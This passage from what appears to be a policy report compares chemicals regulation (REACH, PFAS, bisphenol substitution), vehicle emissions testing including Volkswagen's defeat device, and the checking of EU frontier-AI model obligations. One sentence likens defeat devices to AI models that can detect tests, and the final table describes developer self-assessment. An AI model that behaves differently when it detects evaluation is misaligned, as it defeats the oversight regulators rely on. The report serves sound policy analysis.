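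The EU has lists of this kind. Its main chemicals regulation, REACH, also requires companies to supply safety data on a substance before they sell it, even if no one has identified a danger.

### How REACH works

REACH took effect in 2007. The letters stand for the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, which are also its main steps.

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). It submits a dossier on the substance's properties, uses and hazards, usually jointly with other companies that sell the same substance. Without a registration it may not sell the substance, a principle known as "no data, no market". Testing requirements increase with the amount a company sells.

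| Tonnes per company per year | Main safety data required |
|---|---|
| **Below 1** | No registration |
| **1 to 10** | Physical properties and basic toxicity tests |
| **10 to 100** | Also a short study of repeated exposure, a first screening for effects on reproduction, and a safety assessment |
| **100 to 1,000** | Also a 90-day exposure study and a study of harm to the unborn |
| **Above 1,000** | Also fuller reproductive studies and, in some cases, a cancer study |

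In the evaluation step, ECHA checks some of the dossiers and can order missing tests. National authorities investigate substances that worry them.

The last two steps depend on lists. Authorities first identify "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. The EU moves some of these to an authorisation list, and after a set date companies may use them only with permission for a specific purpose. A restriction bans or limits a substance directly. A national authority or ECHA proposes it, two ECHA committees assess it, the Commission drafts the legal text and the member states vote.

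Registration and restriction differ in who has to produce the evidence. A company that wants to register a substance must supply data even if nobody suspects a problem. To restrict a substance, the authorities have to show that its risk is unacceptable, and companies can keep selling it until the authorities have done so.

The EU's RoHS directive restricts only listed hazardous substances in electrical and electronic equipment. Since July 2006 it has limited lead, mercury, cadmium, one form of chromium and two families of brominated flame retardants. Since 2019 it has also limited four phthalates, which soften plastics. RoHS does not require a manufacturer that stays below these limits to supply toxicity data on any substitutes it uses.

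REACH requires safety data on substitutes, but often too late to influence the choice of a replacement. Suppose the EU restricts a coating chemical that sells 1,500 tonnes a year, and a manufacturer offers a substitute that sells 60 tonnes in its first year. The manufacturer has to supply only the data required for the 10-to-100-tonne band. By the time sales pass 1,000 tonnes and the most extensive tests are required, its customers have already rebuilt their production around the substitute. Tonnage is a proxy for how many people a substance reaches, and it is lowest when companies are choosing a replacement.

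### How far the two laws spread

RoHS spread de facto, through manufacturers' production choices, as well as through legislation. Ordinary tin-lead solder melts at 183°C and the usual lead-free kind at about 217°C, so a factory that used both would need two sets of oven settings and parts, and would have to keep them apart. Most large electronics makers switched entirely to lead-free solder. American aerospace and defence companies, whose equipment RoHS does not cover, would have preferred parts with the old tin-lead finish, but had trouble buying them because suppliers had stopped production.

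China and South Korea adopted their own versions of the RoHS list. California barred the sale of certain devices with screens if their heavy metals would have kept them off the European market under RoHS. This tied part of California's law to a list that Europeans maintain.

REACH spread mainly because other countries passed similar laws. South Korea passed a registration law in 2013, usually called K-REACH, which took effect in 2015. Like REACH, it requires more data at higher tonnages. Turkey has a close copy, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The Korean law was also a response to cases of fatal lung disease, which investigators in 2011 linked to disinfectants that families put in their humidifiers. Manufacturers had sold the chemicals for this use without adequately testing the effects of inhaling them.

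REACH's influence on the United States is disputed. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without new tests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) managed to restrict only a handful. Congress rewrote the act in 2016. The EPA must now review existing chemicals in order of priority and make a safety finding on each new one before it goes on sale.

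The legal scholar Joanne Scott examined REACH's influence in America in *From Brussels with Love* (2009). She described how American campaigners and state officials could use REACH as an example and draw on the data it produced, a less direct process than copying. Her article appeared seven years before the reform, so it is evidence about the preceding debate, not the final law.

That law gives the EPA stronger powers to order tests, but it leaves out REACH's central duty, which is for every company to supply a standard set of data. REACH probably helped to make the old act look weak. American companies also had domestic reasons to want a new federal law, including a growing number of state rules.

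### From bisphenol A to bisphenol S

Shops often print receipts on thermal paper, whose coating darkens when heated. For years the coating usually contained bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical that can mimic the hormone oestrogen. From January 2020 the EU limited BPA in thermal paper to less than 0.02% by weight, mainly to protect cashiers and their unborn children.

Paper makers had an easy replacement in bisphenol S (BPS), which has a similar structure and does the same job. ECHA surveyed the market before the limit took effect and expected BPS to be in about 60% of the EU's thermal paper by 2022.

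By then there was reason to doubt that BPS was safer. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden published a systematic review of the hormonal activity of BPS and another substitute, bisphenol F (BPF). They found 32 studies, 25 done only in cells or other laboratory preparations and seven in animals. Most showed that the substitutes acted on hormones in much the same way as BPA, with potency of the same order of magnitude. On average, BPS had 0.32 times BPA's oestrogenic potency and BPF had 1.07 times.

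Suppose a paper mill replaces all its BPA, gram for gram, with either BPS or BPF. The total oestrogenic potency of the coating falls by 68% with BPS but rises by 7% with BPF. An inspector who tests only for BPA would record a 100% reduction in both cases.

Individual results for BPS varied widely around the average, from about a hundredth of BPA's potency to nine tenths. Potency in a laboratory dish also doesn't establish the harm to a cashier, which depends on how much of the substance gets through the skin and how long it stays in the body. The switch to BPS may have reduced the risk somewhat, but paper makers switched because BPS worked and the restriction did not cover it, not because anyone had shown that it was safer.

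Companies had registered BPS under REACH, and Belgium was evaluating it years before the BPA limit took effect. The EU did not identify it as a substance of very high concern until January 2023. A duty to supply data did not stop companies from replacing BPA with BPS, because nobody had to resolve the open questions about BPS before the switch.

The EU's later rule on food packaging is broader. In December 2024 the Commission banned BPA in most materials that touch food, and also banned other bisphenols that EU law classifies as hazardous, unless it authorises them. But a packaging company can still replace BPA with a bisphenol that regulators have not yet classified.

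### From long-chain PFAS to newer ones

The same problem is larger with PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that repel water, grease and dirt. PFAS break down extremely slowly because their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong. About 10,000 PFAS are known, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), an audit covering January 2020 to March 2026. Studies have linked some of them to cancer, reduced fertility and weaker responses to vaccines.

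Regulators began with PFAS that have long carbon chains. The EU first restricted PFOS, once common in stain repellents and firefighting foam, in 2006, and later restricted PFOA, which manufacturers used to make non-stick coatings. Both have eight carbon atoms. Manufacturers switched to PFAS with four or six carbon atoms, and to molecules with oxygen in the chain, such as GenX. The EU later identified GenX and a four-carbon PFAS as substances of very high concern, and in 2024 it restricted some uses of a six-carbon PFAS.

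The four-carbon replacement for PFOS leaves the human body in weeks, whereas PFOS takes years. But short-chain PFAS also persist in the environment for an extremely long time. They move easily through water and are harder to filter out than long-chain PFAS, so people may keep taking them in even though their bodies get rid of them faster.

The auditors found that restricting one PFAS often leads companies to use another that is already on the market. Joëlle Elvinger, who led the audit, said at its launch that assessing the hazards of a PFAS takes six years on average and restricting it takes another five (Klatt, 2026, *PFAS*). At that pace, if manufacturers had three substitutes ready and regulators started on each one only after it had replaced the last, assessing and restricting all four chemicals would take 44 years, even if every switch were immediate.

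Lists can also name groups of substances. *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants* (2026), an article by the French campaign group Générations Futures, reports that the EU has added a family of PFAS with nine to 21 carbon atoms to its list of persistent organic pollutants, the legal category for long-lasting chemicals that accumulate in living things. A manufacturer that used the nine-carbon version cannot simply switch to the ten-carbon one, but it may still be able to use a related substance with a shorter chain.

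### Restricting the whole class

In 2023 authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed restricting all PFAS at once. Their definition is based on structure and, with a few exceptions, covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom, whatever the length of its chain. *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, by the law firm CMS, says the proposal covers about 14,000 chemicals. This is more than the auditors' figure because nobody has a fixed count of the class, but a rule based on structure does not need one.

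Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) calls the PFAS proposal a "market-wide, class-based restriction". The argument for restricting PFAS as a group is that they, or the substances they break down into, persist, so emissions accumulate. If a particular PFAS is found to be toxic decades later, it will be hard to remove from soil and groundwater. ECHA's risk committee, which assesses hazards and emissions, accepted that PFAS warrant a group-wide restriction, according to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*.

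Opponents reply that the class is too mixed. A gas in a heat pump, a coating on a raincoat and a solid plastic in a heart implant all count as PFAS, but people are exposed to them in very different ways. Some uses also have no good alternative yet. A class rule therefore includes exemptions, known as derogations, and much of the work has gone into deciding which to allow.

In its final opinion, adopted on 2 March 2026, the risk committee wanted exempt companies to keep a PFAS management plan for each site, label consumer products, inform their customers and report emissions to ECHA. The socio-economic committee, which weighs costs and alternatives, adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, more than five years after the formal process began in July 2021, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. It supports a ban with specific exceptions, as Jornal de Brasília's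 *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) reported. The member states still have to vote on the restriction, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the planned date for the legislation.

Five years for the whole class is about as long as a restriction on one PFAS usually takes. But the breadth of the proposal has strained the evaluators' capacity. In slides from June, ECHA (2026) listed eight sectors added after public comments, including military uses, explosives, printing and technical textiles. The committees took these sectors into account but did not evaluate each in detail. When the evidence is thin, granting an exemption could let a large source of emissions continue, and refusing one could remove a product that people need.

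Waiting for the class rule has held up other EU restrictions. According to the auditors, the EU has not begun a new procedure to restrict any other PFAS since the proposal. Some member states have gone ahead alone, including France, which banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing from January 2026. The EU can still add substances to its list of persistent pollutants, as it did with the family of long-chain PFAS, but it usually does so after an international agreement.

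Companies can also avoid a rule that covers a whole class of chemicals by switching to a similar chemical just outside the class. RoHS bans the family of flame retardants called PBDEs. Many manufacturers replaced the most heavily used PBDE with DBDPE, which is almost identical but falls outside the family because it has two carbon atoms in place of one oxygen atom. In November 2025 the EU identified DBDPE as a substance of very high concern because it is very persistent and builds up in living things.

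### Missing data in the dossiers

A duty to supply evidence on every substance would catch DBDPE and BPS as well as the chemicals they replaced, but only if companies supply the evidence and someone reads it, and neither has happened reliably.

The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the German Environment Agency screened nearly 2,000 dossiers for substances sold in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year, which carry the heaviest duties. The results, published in 2015, showed that 58% of the dossiers failed to meet the requirements for at least one property examined. Most of the others were too complicated to judge by a standard screening, often because the company had used data on a similar substance or a computer model instead of a test. The companies whose dossiers failed had sold substances without supplying evidence the law required, though the substances were not necessarily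 dangerous.

ECHA's own checks found a higher rate. In 2018 it completed 286 checks and asked for more information in 211 of them, or 74%. This is a poor estimate for all dossiers, because ECHA selects those it suspects have a serious gap. The German figure is a better guide to the system as a whole, although it covers only the substances with the highest sales.

ECHA at first had to check only 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, but the EU raised the minimum to 20% after the poor results. If 580 of 1,000 dossiers were deficient and ECHA checked 200 at random, it would find about 116 of the deficient ones and miss about 464, even if it caught every fault in those it checked. Choosing suspicious dossiers would find more, but a company whose dossier looked ordinary would still have a good chance of avoiding a check.

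For PFAS, the auditors concluded that "no data, no market" had mostly not been applied in practice. Klatt reports two of the reasons Elvinger gave: most PFAS are not registered under REACH, and the law requires full test data only above 1,000 tonnes a year. Many PFAS sell in much smaller amounts. REACH also exempts polymers, the long molecules that make up plastics, from registration, and these include the fluorinated plastics in cables, seals and non-stick pans.

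Enforcement of the lists is also uneven. In the auditors' survey, a third of the 27 member states had carried out no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025. A list is easier to enforce than a duty to supply data because a laboratory can test a product, such as a jacket, for a named substance, but enforcement still depends on someone buying and testing products.

### Measured exposure, benefits and costs

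Lists have sometimes worked very well, because ending the use of a named substance can greatly reduce people's exposure to it. Between 1999 and 2018, average blood levels in Americans fell by more than 85% for PFOS and more than 70% for PFOA, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The manufacturer 3M had stopped making PFOS in the United States by 2002, and eight companies agreed with the EPA to phase out PFOA by 2015. The fall therefore owes more to American manufacturers and the EPA than to REACH. The figures don't show whether exposure to PFAS as a whole fell as much, because routine blood tests cover only a few of them.

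Some substitutes are safer than the chemicals they replace. In urine samples that Germany has stored from students for decades, traces of the phthalate DEHP declined over time, while traces of DINCH, one of its replacements, became common. The EU's food safety authority originally set the tolerable daily intake of DINCH at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, 20 times the figure for DEHP. The authorities had toxicity data on DINCH, and on that evidence the switch reduced the risk.

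Forecasts of monetary costs and benefits favour restrictions overall. For restrictions proposed between 2016 and 2020, ECHA put the health benefits it could quantify at about €2.1 billion a year and the costs at about €0.5 billion. Such forecasts can overstate the benefits if they assume a safer substitute than companies actually choose.

Estimates for the PFAS proposal differ too much to support a firm conclusion. A European Commission study found that pollution at current levels would cost Europe about €440 billion by 2050, according to The Brussels Times' *'Forever chemicals' pollution may cost EU €440b by 2050*. A complete ban by 2040 could save €110 billion of that, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Environmental remediation of PFAS could cost €1.5 trillion says European Commission report*. The health portion of the estimate counts only a few PFAS that the EU already regulates, so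 the true saving could be larger. Huppe's *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’* (2026) cites a much higher estimate for health care alone, €52 billion to €84 billion a year. The lower figure adds up to €1.3 trillion over 25 years.

On the other side, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee estimated that a restriction would cost €562.8 billion in the first year and recommended unlimited exemptions, according to LexBlog. It focused on aerospace, defence, semiconductors and green technology, where it judged the potential for substitution low or moderate. In *Debunking the PFAS competitiveness report*, the campaign group ChemSec (2026) accused what appears to be the same study of making sweeping claims.

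The first-year figure is five times the Commission's estimate of the saving, but the two are not comparable because the first-year figure reflects a shock to industries that depend on PFAS today, while the saving is spread over decades. The proposal's transition periods and exemptions are meant to avoid much of that shock. The industry study makes a good case for exempting uses that have no alternative, but a much weaker one for leaving PFAS in ski wax and raincoats.

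### When a rule resists substitution

Listing substances by name protects people if the alternatives are safer or if the harm is specific to one substance. It fails when a company can switch to an unlisted substance with the same useful and harmful properties. Companies did this legally with BPS and the newer PFAS.

A class rule covers these closely related chemicals if regulators define the class by the feature that causes concern. For PFAS that feature is persistence, which chemical structure predicts well. If regulators define the class by a feature less closely related to the harm, they ban harmless chemicals and leave out dangerous related ones like DBDPE.

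A duty to produce evidence can cover substances outside any class, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But it can prevent a regrettable substitution only if companies supply the evidence before a substitute is in wide use, and regulators check it and refuse any substitute that lacks important tests. REACH only partly meets these conditions, because it ties the tests to tonnage and ECHA checks a minority of dossiers.

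The chemicals record therefore suggests that, where close substitutes exist, requiring evidence on every product or regulating a whole class limits substitution better than listing individual substances, as long as the evidence is checked before the market has switched.

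## Vehicle emissions: when the tested quantity tracks the harm and when it does not

Since the late 1960s, carmakers have had to show that a new model meets limits on exhaust pollution before they can sell it in the United States. They can't leave tests until sales have grown, as companies selling substitute chemicals in Europe can with many of theirs. Testing before sale protects people only if the test measures something closely related to the harm. Pollution from American petrol cars fell enormously under tests that met this condition, but people died because the tests for European diesel cars didn't meet it.

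Car exhaust causes illness and early death, but nobody can trace a particular death to a particular car. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023) points out that even measuring how much each car pollutes as people drive it would be prohibitively expensive. Regulators therefore rely on a proxy measure, a quantity that a rule tests because the harm itself is hard to measure. For cars, it is the grams of a pollutant emitted per mile or kilometre during a standard test. Frontier-model laws similarly use training compute as a proxy for capability.

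An emissions test result tracks harm only if the car pollutes on the road roughly as it did in the test, the pollution reaches the air that people breathe, and it makes them ill. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, every car can pass the test without the rule reducing harm.

### California's power to set its own standards

California developed the country's first vehicle emission standards in the 1960s, in response to severe smog. In 1967 Congress barred every state except California from setting its own standards for new vehicles. This spared carmakers from having to meet many different state rules. One of California's congressmen argued that the state's pioneering work offered the nation "a unique laboratory", according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025).

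California has to ask the EPA to waive the ban for each new set of standards. Under the Clean Air Act, as summarised in EPA's *Vehicle Emissions California Waivers and Authorizations*, the agency must agree unless it finds one of three things:

- California was arbitrary in deciding that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones.
- California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
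- The standards are inconsistent with the part of the Act on federal vehicle standards, which covers matters such as technical feasibility and the time manufacturers need to adapt.

By early 2025 California had received more than 100 waivers. The EPA had refused one request, in 2008, and withdrawn one waiver, in 2019, both over greenhouse gases. Congress revoked three more in 2025, and litigation over other waivers was continuing in September 2026, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*.

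Other states may adopt California's standards without asking the EPA, but they must copy them exactly and give manufacturers at least two years' notice. Carmakers therefore face just two programmes for new vehicles, one federal and one Californian, as the EPA (2024) noted in a waiver decision. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have adopted at least some of California's standards, and together with California they account for about 40% of new cars and light trucks. No such restriction applies to AI laws, and New York and Illinois have each altered California's template.

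Carmakers did not at first sell their cleaner Californian cars everywhere, even though the California effect is named after the state. Jacobsen and colleagues used old tests of about 1,000 cars in five cities. Emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) fell in California with the 1966 models, when the state's limits began, but fell in the rest of the country only with the 1968 models, when federal limits began, so manufacturers found it worthwhile to keep two versions for two years.

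After several north-eastern states moved to adopt California's rules, carmakers agreed to sell cars nationwide that were cleaner than federal law required, beginning in the north-east with the 1999 models. Pressure from governments other than California's seems to have mattered at least as much as the cost of running two production lines.

### Catalysts, unleaded petrol and the Euro standards

The emission limits of the mid-1970s were strict enough that nearly every new American car needed a catalytic converter. Precious metals in the converter turn carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and, in later designs, nitrogen oxides into less harmful gases. Lead coats the metals and stops them working, so the new cars had to run on unleaded petrol. The limits on other pollutants therefore helped to remove lead, which damages children's brains, from petrol.

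The need for unleaded petrol also limited how far carmakers could spread catalysts by themselves. A catalyst in a car shipped to a country that sold only leaded petrol would soon have failed. Refineries rarely pay for cleaner fuel unless a government requires it, so governments had to adopt the fuel rule (de jure spread) before carmakers could choose to sell the same car there (de facto spread). Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

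In Europe, the push for stricter limits in the 1980s came largely from Germany. Germans were worried about acid rain. Their carmakers also already built cleaner cars for export to the United States, so stricter European rules would give them an advantage over rivals without that experience. This is a fairly clear case of exporters supporting a rule at home that they already followed abroad.

Europe's Euro 1 limits took effect in 1992 and required sophisticated catalysts on petrol cars. The EU then tightened the limits with Euro 2 in 1996, Euro 3 in 2000, Euro 4 in 2005, Euro 5 in 2009 and Euro 6 in 2014. Most developing countries that adopted strict limits, including China and South Africa, copied the European ones, usually several years late. Chile mainly followed the American standards. By 2017, more than 70% of the vehicles sold worldwide were certified under EU standards.

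Of the two leading standards, most of the world copied the European one, even though the American limits on nitrogen oxides were tighter. Recent European limits were tighter than the American ones on carbon monoxide.

### Do trade and investment carry stricter standards?

*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) tested whether car exports and foreign investment lead developing countries to adopt stricter emission limits. The main sample covered up to 147 countries and excluded rich countries and EU members. Each country's 2008 rules for petrol cars were graded from 0 (anything weaker than Euro 1) to 4 (equivalent to Euro 4).

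To measure the influence of exports, Perkins and Neumayer multiplied the value of the cars and parts a country sold to each foreign market by that market's grade, then added up the results. A country that exports $2 billion to a market graded 5 and $1 billion to a market graded 1 scores 11. If it sent all $3 billion to the laxer market, it would score 3. For investment, they used the value of foreign companies' holdings in the country's car industry, regardless of the standards in the investors' home countries.

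Countries that scored higher on either measure tended to have stricter rules. After controlling for income and the number of cars, a country one standard deviation higher on the export measure had 90% higher odds of being a step further up the scale, which would turn an even chance into about two in three. For the investment measure, the odds were 45% higher, which would turn an even chance into about 59%.

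The result for exports is more reliable than the result for investment. It held when the researchers followed the same countries from 1993 to 2008, which rules out explanations based on fixed differences between them. The result for investment did not hold, but the data had so many gaps that this is little evidence either way. Exporters may have lobbied for the stricter rules, or governments may have copied the rules of their main export markets, and we can't tell which from this study.

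The pattern may also be specific to products such as cars, which, unlike power stations, cross borders and have to meet the buyer's rules. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined the overall pollution-control costs that US states' rules imposed on businesses between 1977 and 1994, and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states.

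Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins (2015), in *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology*, estimated that tightening a country's limits by one Euro step raises the inflow of foreign emission-control patents by about 14%. But the grades in these studies measure legal requirements, so a country could reach grade 4 without its air getting any cleaner.

### A fall of more than 99%

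New cars in the United States now emit far less of the pollutants covered by emissions limits. The average new vehicle emitted 83 grams of carbon monoxide per mile in the 1960s and 0.5 grams in 2020, according to Jacobsen and colleagues. Hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides also fell by more than 99%. Carbon dioxide, which these limits do not cover, fell by only 55% between 1957 and 2017.

Better engineering might have produced some of the fall in emissions without any rules, so the researchers looked for cases in which limits changed more for some vehicles than for others. One was the gap between California and the other states in 1966 and 1967. Another came in the 1990s, when new federal limits on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons tightened more for light trucks than for cars, and emissions from trucks fell by more. Overall, lowering a limit by 10% reduced emissions by roughly 5% to 10%. The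 researchers concluded that the standards caused between half and all of the long-term fall.

These limits applied to a laboratory test, so emissions in actual use might not have fallen. Jacobsen and colleagues checked this with 65 million records from used vehicles. In Colorado's compulsory inspections, emissions fell by about 90% between the 1982 and 2010 models, much as they had in the tests of new vehicles. Roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars also showed a fall. The sensors are too imprecise to measure its exact size, but manufacturers can't easily program a car to emit less when it passes one.

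American regulators also check cars after several years of use. Manufacturers test samples of vehicles driven up to 150,000 miles, the EPA audits some of the results, and models that fail are recalled for repair. Between 1975 and 2008, recalls covered 80 million vehicles, about 16% of those sold, though some were for minor matters. Because recalls are expensive, companies leave a margin below the legal limit. New vehicles typically emitted about half of what the law allowed.

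When early vehicle emission limits covered only carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, manufacturers adjusted how engines burned fuel, and nitrogen oxides rose slightly. Most of the pollution now comes from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, which the limits barely affect, and stricter rules for new cars can encourage people to keep old ones longer. Even so, Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that the benefits of the standards in force from 2004 to 2016 were 10 to 15 times their costs.

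### How diesel passed the test

The failure in Europe began with a policy on a different pollutant, carbon dioxide. In 1998 European carmakers promised the European Commission they would cut new cars' average emissions of it by about a quarter within ten years, and binding limits followed in 2009. A diesel engine uses less fuel than a similar petrol engine and so emits less carbon dioxide per kilometre. Most European governments also taxed diesel less than petrol. Diesels rose from about one in seven new cars in western Europe in 1990 to more than half in 2011.

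Diesel engines emit more nitrogen oxides than petrol engines. These gases damage the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. EU law allowed for the difference by setting a looser limit for diesel cars, which under Euro 4 could emit 0.25 grams per kilometre, compared with 0.08 for petrol cars. American limits at the time were the same for both fuels.

Euro 6 reduced the diesel limit to 0.08 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, but the limit applied only in the laboratory. The car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes at a comfortable temperature, with gentle acceleration and an average speed of about 34 kilometres an hour. Few people drive like that. Manufacturers also had a reason to clean the exhaust less thoroughly outside the test, because one common device needs extra fuel to clear the nitrogen oxides it traps, and another injects a urea solution that the owner has to refill.

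In *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel NOx emissions in 11 major vehicle markets*, Anenberg, Miller and colleagues (2017) reviewed more than 30 studies of how much diesel vehicles emit in use. Multiplying their averages by the legal limits gives an idea of what the stricter limit achieved on the road.

| Diesel cars | Limit (grams per km) | Road emissions as a multiple of the limit | Road emissions (grams per km) |
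|---|---|---|---|
| **Euro 4** | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| **Euro 6, before road testing** | 0.08 | 5.7 | 0.46 |
| **Change** | −68% | | −43% |

The stricter limit did some good, but much less than it appeared to. An official who looked only at certificates would have thought new diesels were nearly as clean as petrol cars.

About 11 million Volkswagen diesel vehicles worldwide contained a defeat device, software that recognised an emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. It detected a test from signs such as the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers.

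### The road test in California

Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had hired them to measure the on-road emissions of European-designed diesels sold in the United States. The contract was worth about $69,000, according to CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre.

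*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports road tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable emissions instruments. The researchers drove the cars on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads, and drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle in a state laboratory. The American limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

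| Car | In the laboratory (grams per km) | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| **A, with a trap** | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| **B, with urea injection** | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| **C, with urea injection** | Not measured | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. None of the cars showed a fault code. The engines were already warm, so cold starts, which usually raise emissions, could not explain the difference. The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

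Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars, but Car C showed that a diesel could meet a strict limit in most ordinary driving. California's regulator and the EPA followed up on the results, and the EPA publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015. The scandal has cost the company at least $22 billion in the United States.

### Counting the excess

To estimate the harm, Anenberg and colleagues compared what diesel vehicles emitted on the road in 2015 with what they would have emitted if they had met the limits there. In 11 markets with about 80% of the world's diesel vehicle sales, the difference was 4.6 million tonnes of nitrogen oxides. Using models of how the pollution spreads and affects health, the researchers attributed about 38,000 early deaths that year to this excess, with a range of 23,000 to 47,000.

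Europe had about 11,500 of these deaths, China 10,700 and India 9,400, according to ICCT's *New study quantifies global health, environmental impacts of excess nitrogen oxide emissions*. Lorries and buses produced 76% of the excess emissions worldwide, but in Europe cars and vans caused about six in ten of the deaths.

Countries that adopted the European limits also adopted the European way of testing cars against them. Anenberg and colleagues assumed that cars in India, Brazil, South Korea and other countries with Euro-style rules exceeded the limits on the road by as much as cars in Europe did. If they were right, the world's most popular standard spread a test that missed these excess emissions.

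### What changed when testing moved to the road

The EU was already preparing a road test before the Volkswagen scandal. ICCT (2014) compiled road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars, and nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the group working on the new test. People working on the test therefore knew about the gap between laboratory and road emissions while companies were still selling the cars.

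Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass emissions tests on the road as well as in the laboratory. A tester attaches portable instruments to the exhaust and drives for about 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on country roads and on motorways. At first the EU allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly to cover measurement error, and later about 1.5 times. Even a car that only just met the first allowance would emit 0.17 grams per kilometre, 63% less than the Euro 6 average in the earlier table.

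Anenberg and colleagues expected the road test as first adopted to bring emissions down only to about four times the limit, because it left out cold starts and much hard driving. They thought a stronger version, with independent checks on cars already in use, could bring emissions down to 1.2 times the limit. The EU later added cold starts and checks on cars in use. In roadside measurements in European cities since then, diesels approved under the road test have had much lower emissions than earlier Euro 6 models.

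Lorries built to the Euro V standard emitted 1.9 to 3.9 times their limit in real use. The next standard, Euro VI, introduced road checks with portable instruments, and the ratio fell to between 1 and 1.5, even though the limit was much lower. Euro VI also introduced a more realistic laboratory cycle, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the road checks.

### Three faults with different remedies

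Cheating was only one of three faults in the diesel scandal, and probably not the deadliest, though accounts of the scandal often focus on it.

Limiting carbon dioxide was reasonable because it does real harm, but European policy mistakenly rewarded diesel for emitting less of it while allowing diesel cars three times as much nitrogen oxide as petrol cars. A perfect test would not have corrected this. According to ICCT, nitrogen oxides from diesel vehicles caused about 28,500 early deaths in the EU in 2015. About 17,000 of those deaths would have occurred even if every vehicle had met its limit, though many of the 17,000 were due to lorries, which would have run on diesel anyway. The remedy was to hold both fuels to the same strict limit, as the United States did.

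The test was also unlike real driving. Anenberg and colleagues considered this the main source of the excess, because the test procedures legally allowed higher emissions in normal use. Volkswagen installed its software in cars and vans, so the software explains none of the excess from lorries and buses. In the United States, where the fraud came to light, diesel cars and vans of all makes caused only about 100 of the 1,100 deaths from excess emissions in 2015.

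Deliberate cheating needs a different remedy, because a more realistic test achieves little if the car can still detect it. The same problem arises with AI models that can detect tests. Unannounced checks by people the manufacturer does not choose are much harder to evade. But the line between cheating and exploiting a weak test is not always clear. Many manufacturers reduced pollution control in cool weather and said this protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that they could not justify such software if it operated for most of the year in normal driving.

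### When a strict limit works

The American rule for petrol cars worked and the European rule for diesels failed, although both relied on laboratory tests. A likely reason is that diesel manufacturers had more to gain from reducing emission controls outside the test. Once a petrol car has a catalyst, switching it off saves almost nothing. Diesel controls use fuel or urea whenever they run, so running them less saved money. American checks on older cars also penalised manufacturers whose controls wore out, but these checks used the same laboratory cycle and would not have caught Volkswagen.

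Even when measured honestly, grams per kilometre is only an indirect measure of harm. Between 1990 and 2018, emissions per mile from new American vehicles fell by 75% to 95%, while the concentrations of the main related pollutants in the air fell by 20% to 75%. Old cars, extra driving and other sources of pollution account for the difference. But the tests measured gases that damaged people's lungs or formed smog, so real reductions in them were worthwhile.

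The record on vehicle emissions therefore supports strict limits only if the tested quantity closely tracks the harm and someone checks it in real use.

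## How compliance with frontier-model rules is checked

The developer of a frontier model writes much of its own standard, runs most of the tests and describes the results to the regulator, so the rules' effect depends heavily on who else examines the evidence. Carmakers, by contrast, do not set their own emissions limits, and outsiders with portable instruments eventually found out what Volkswagen's diesels emitted.

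The table follows one duty under the Code, to release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable.

| Step | Who judges first | On what evidence | Who can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Write the framework** | The company | Its own view of acceptable risk | The AI Office, which receives the full text |
| **Assess the model** | The company, usually with outside evaluators it engages | Tests, mostly before release | The AI Office, by running its own evaluation |
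| **Report an incident** | The company, which decides whether the event qualifies | Its own logs and investigation | The AI Office, if it hears of the event |
| **Answer questions** | The AI Office | Documents and answers from the company | The EU's courts |
| **Correct the fault** | The company, unless the AI Office orders a change | New tests and an updated report | The AI Office and the courts |

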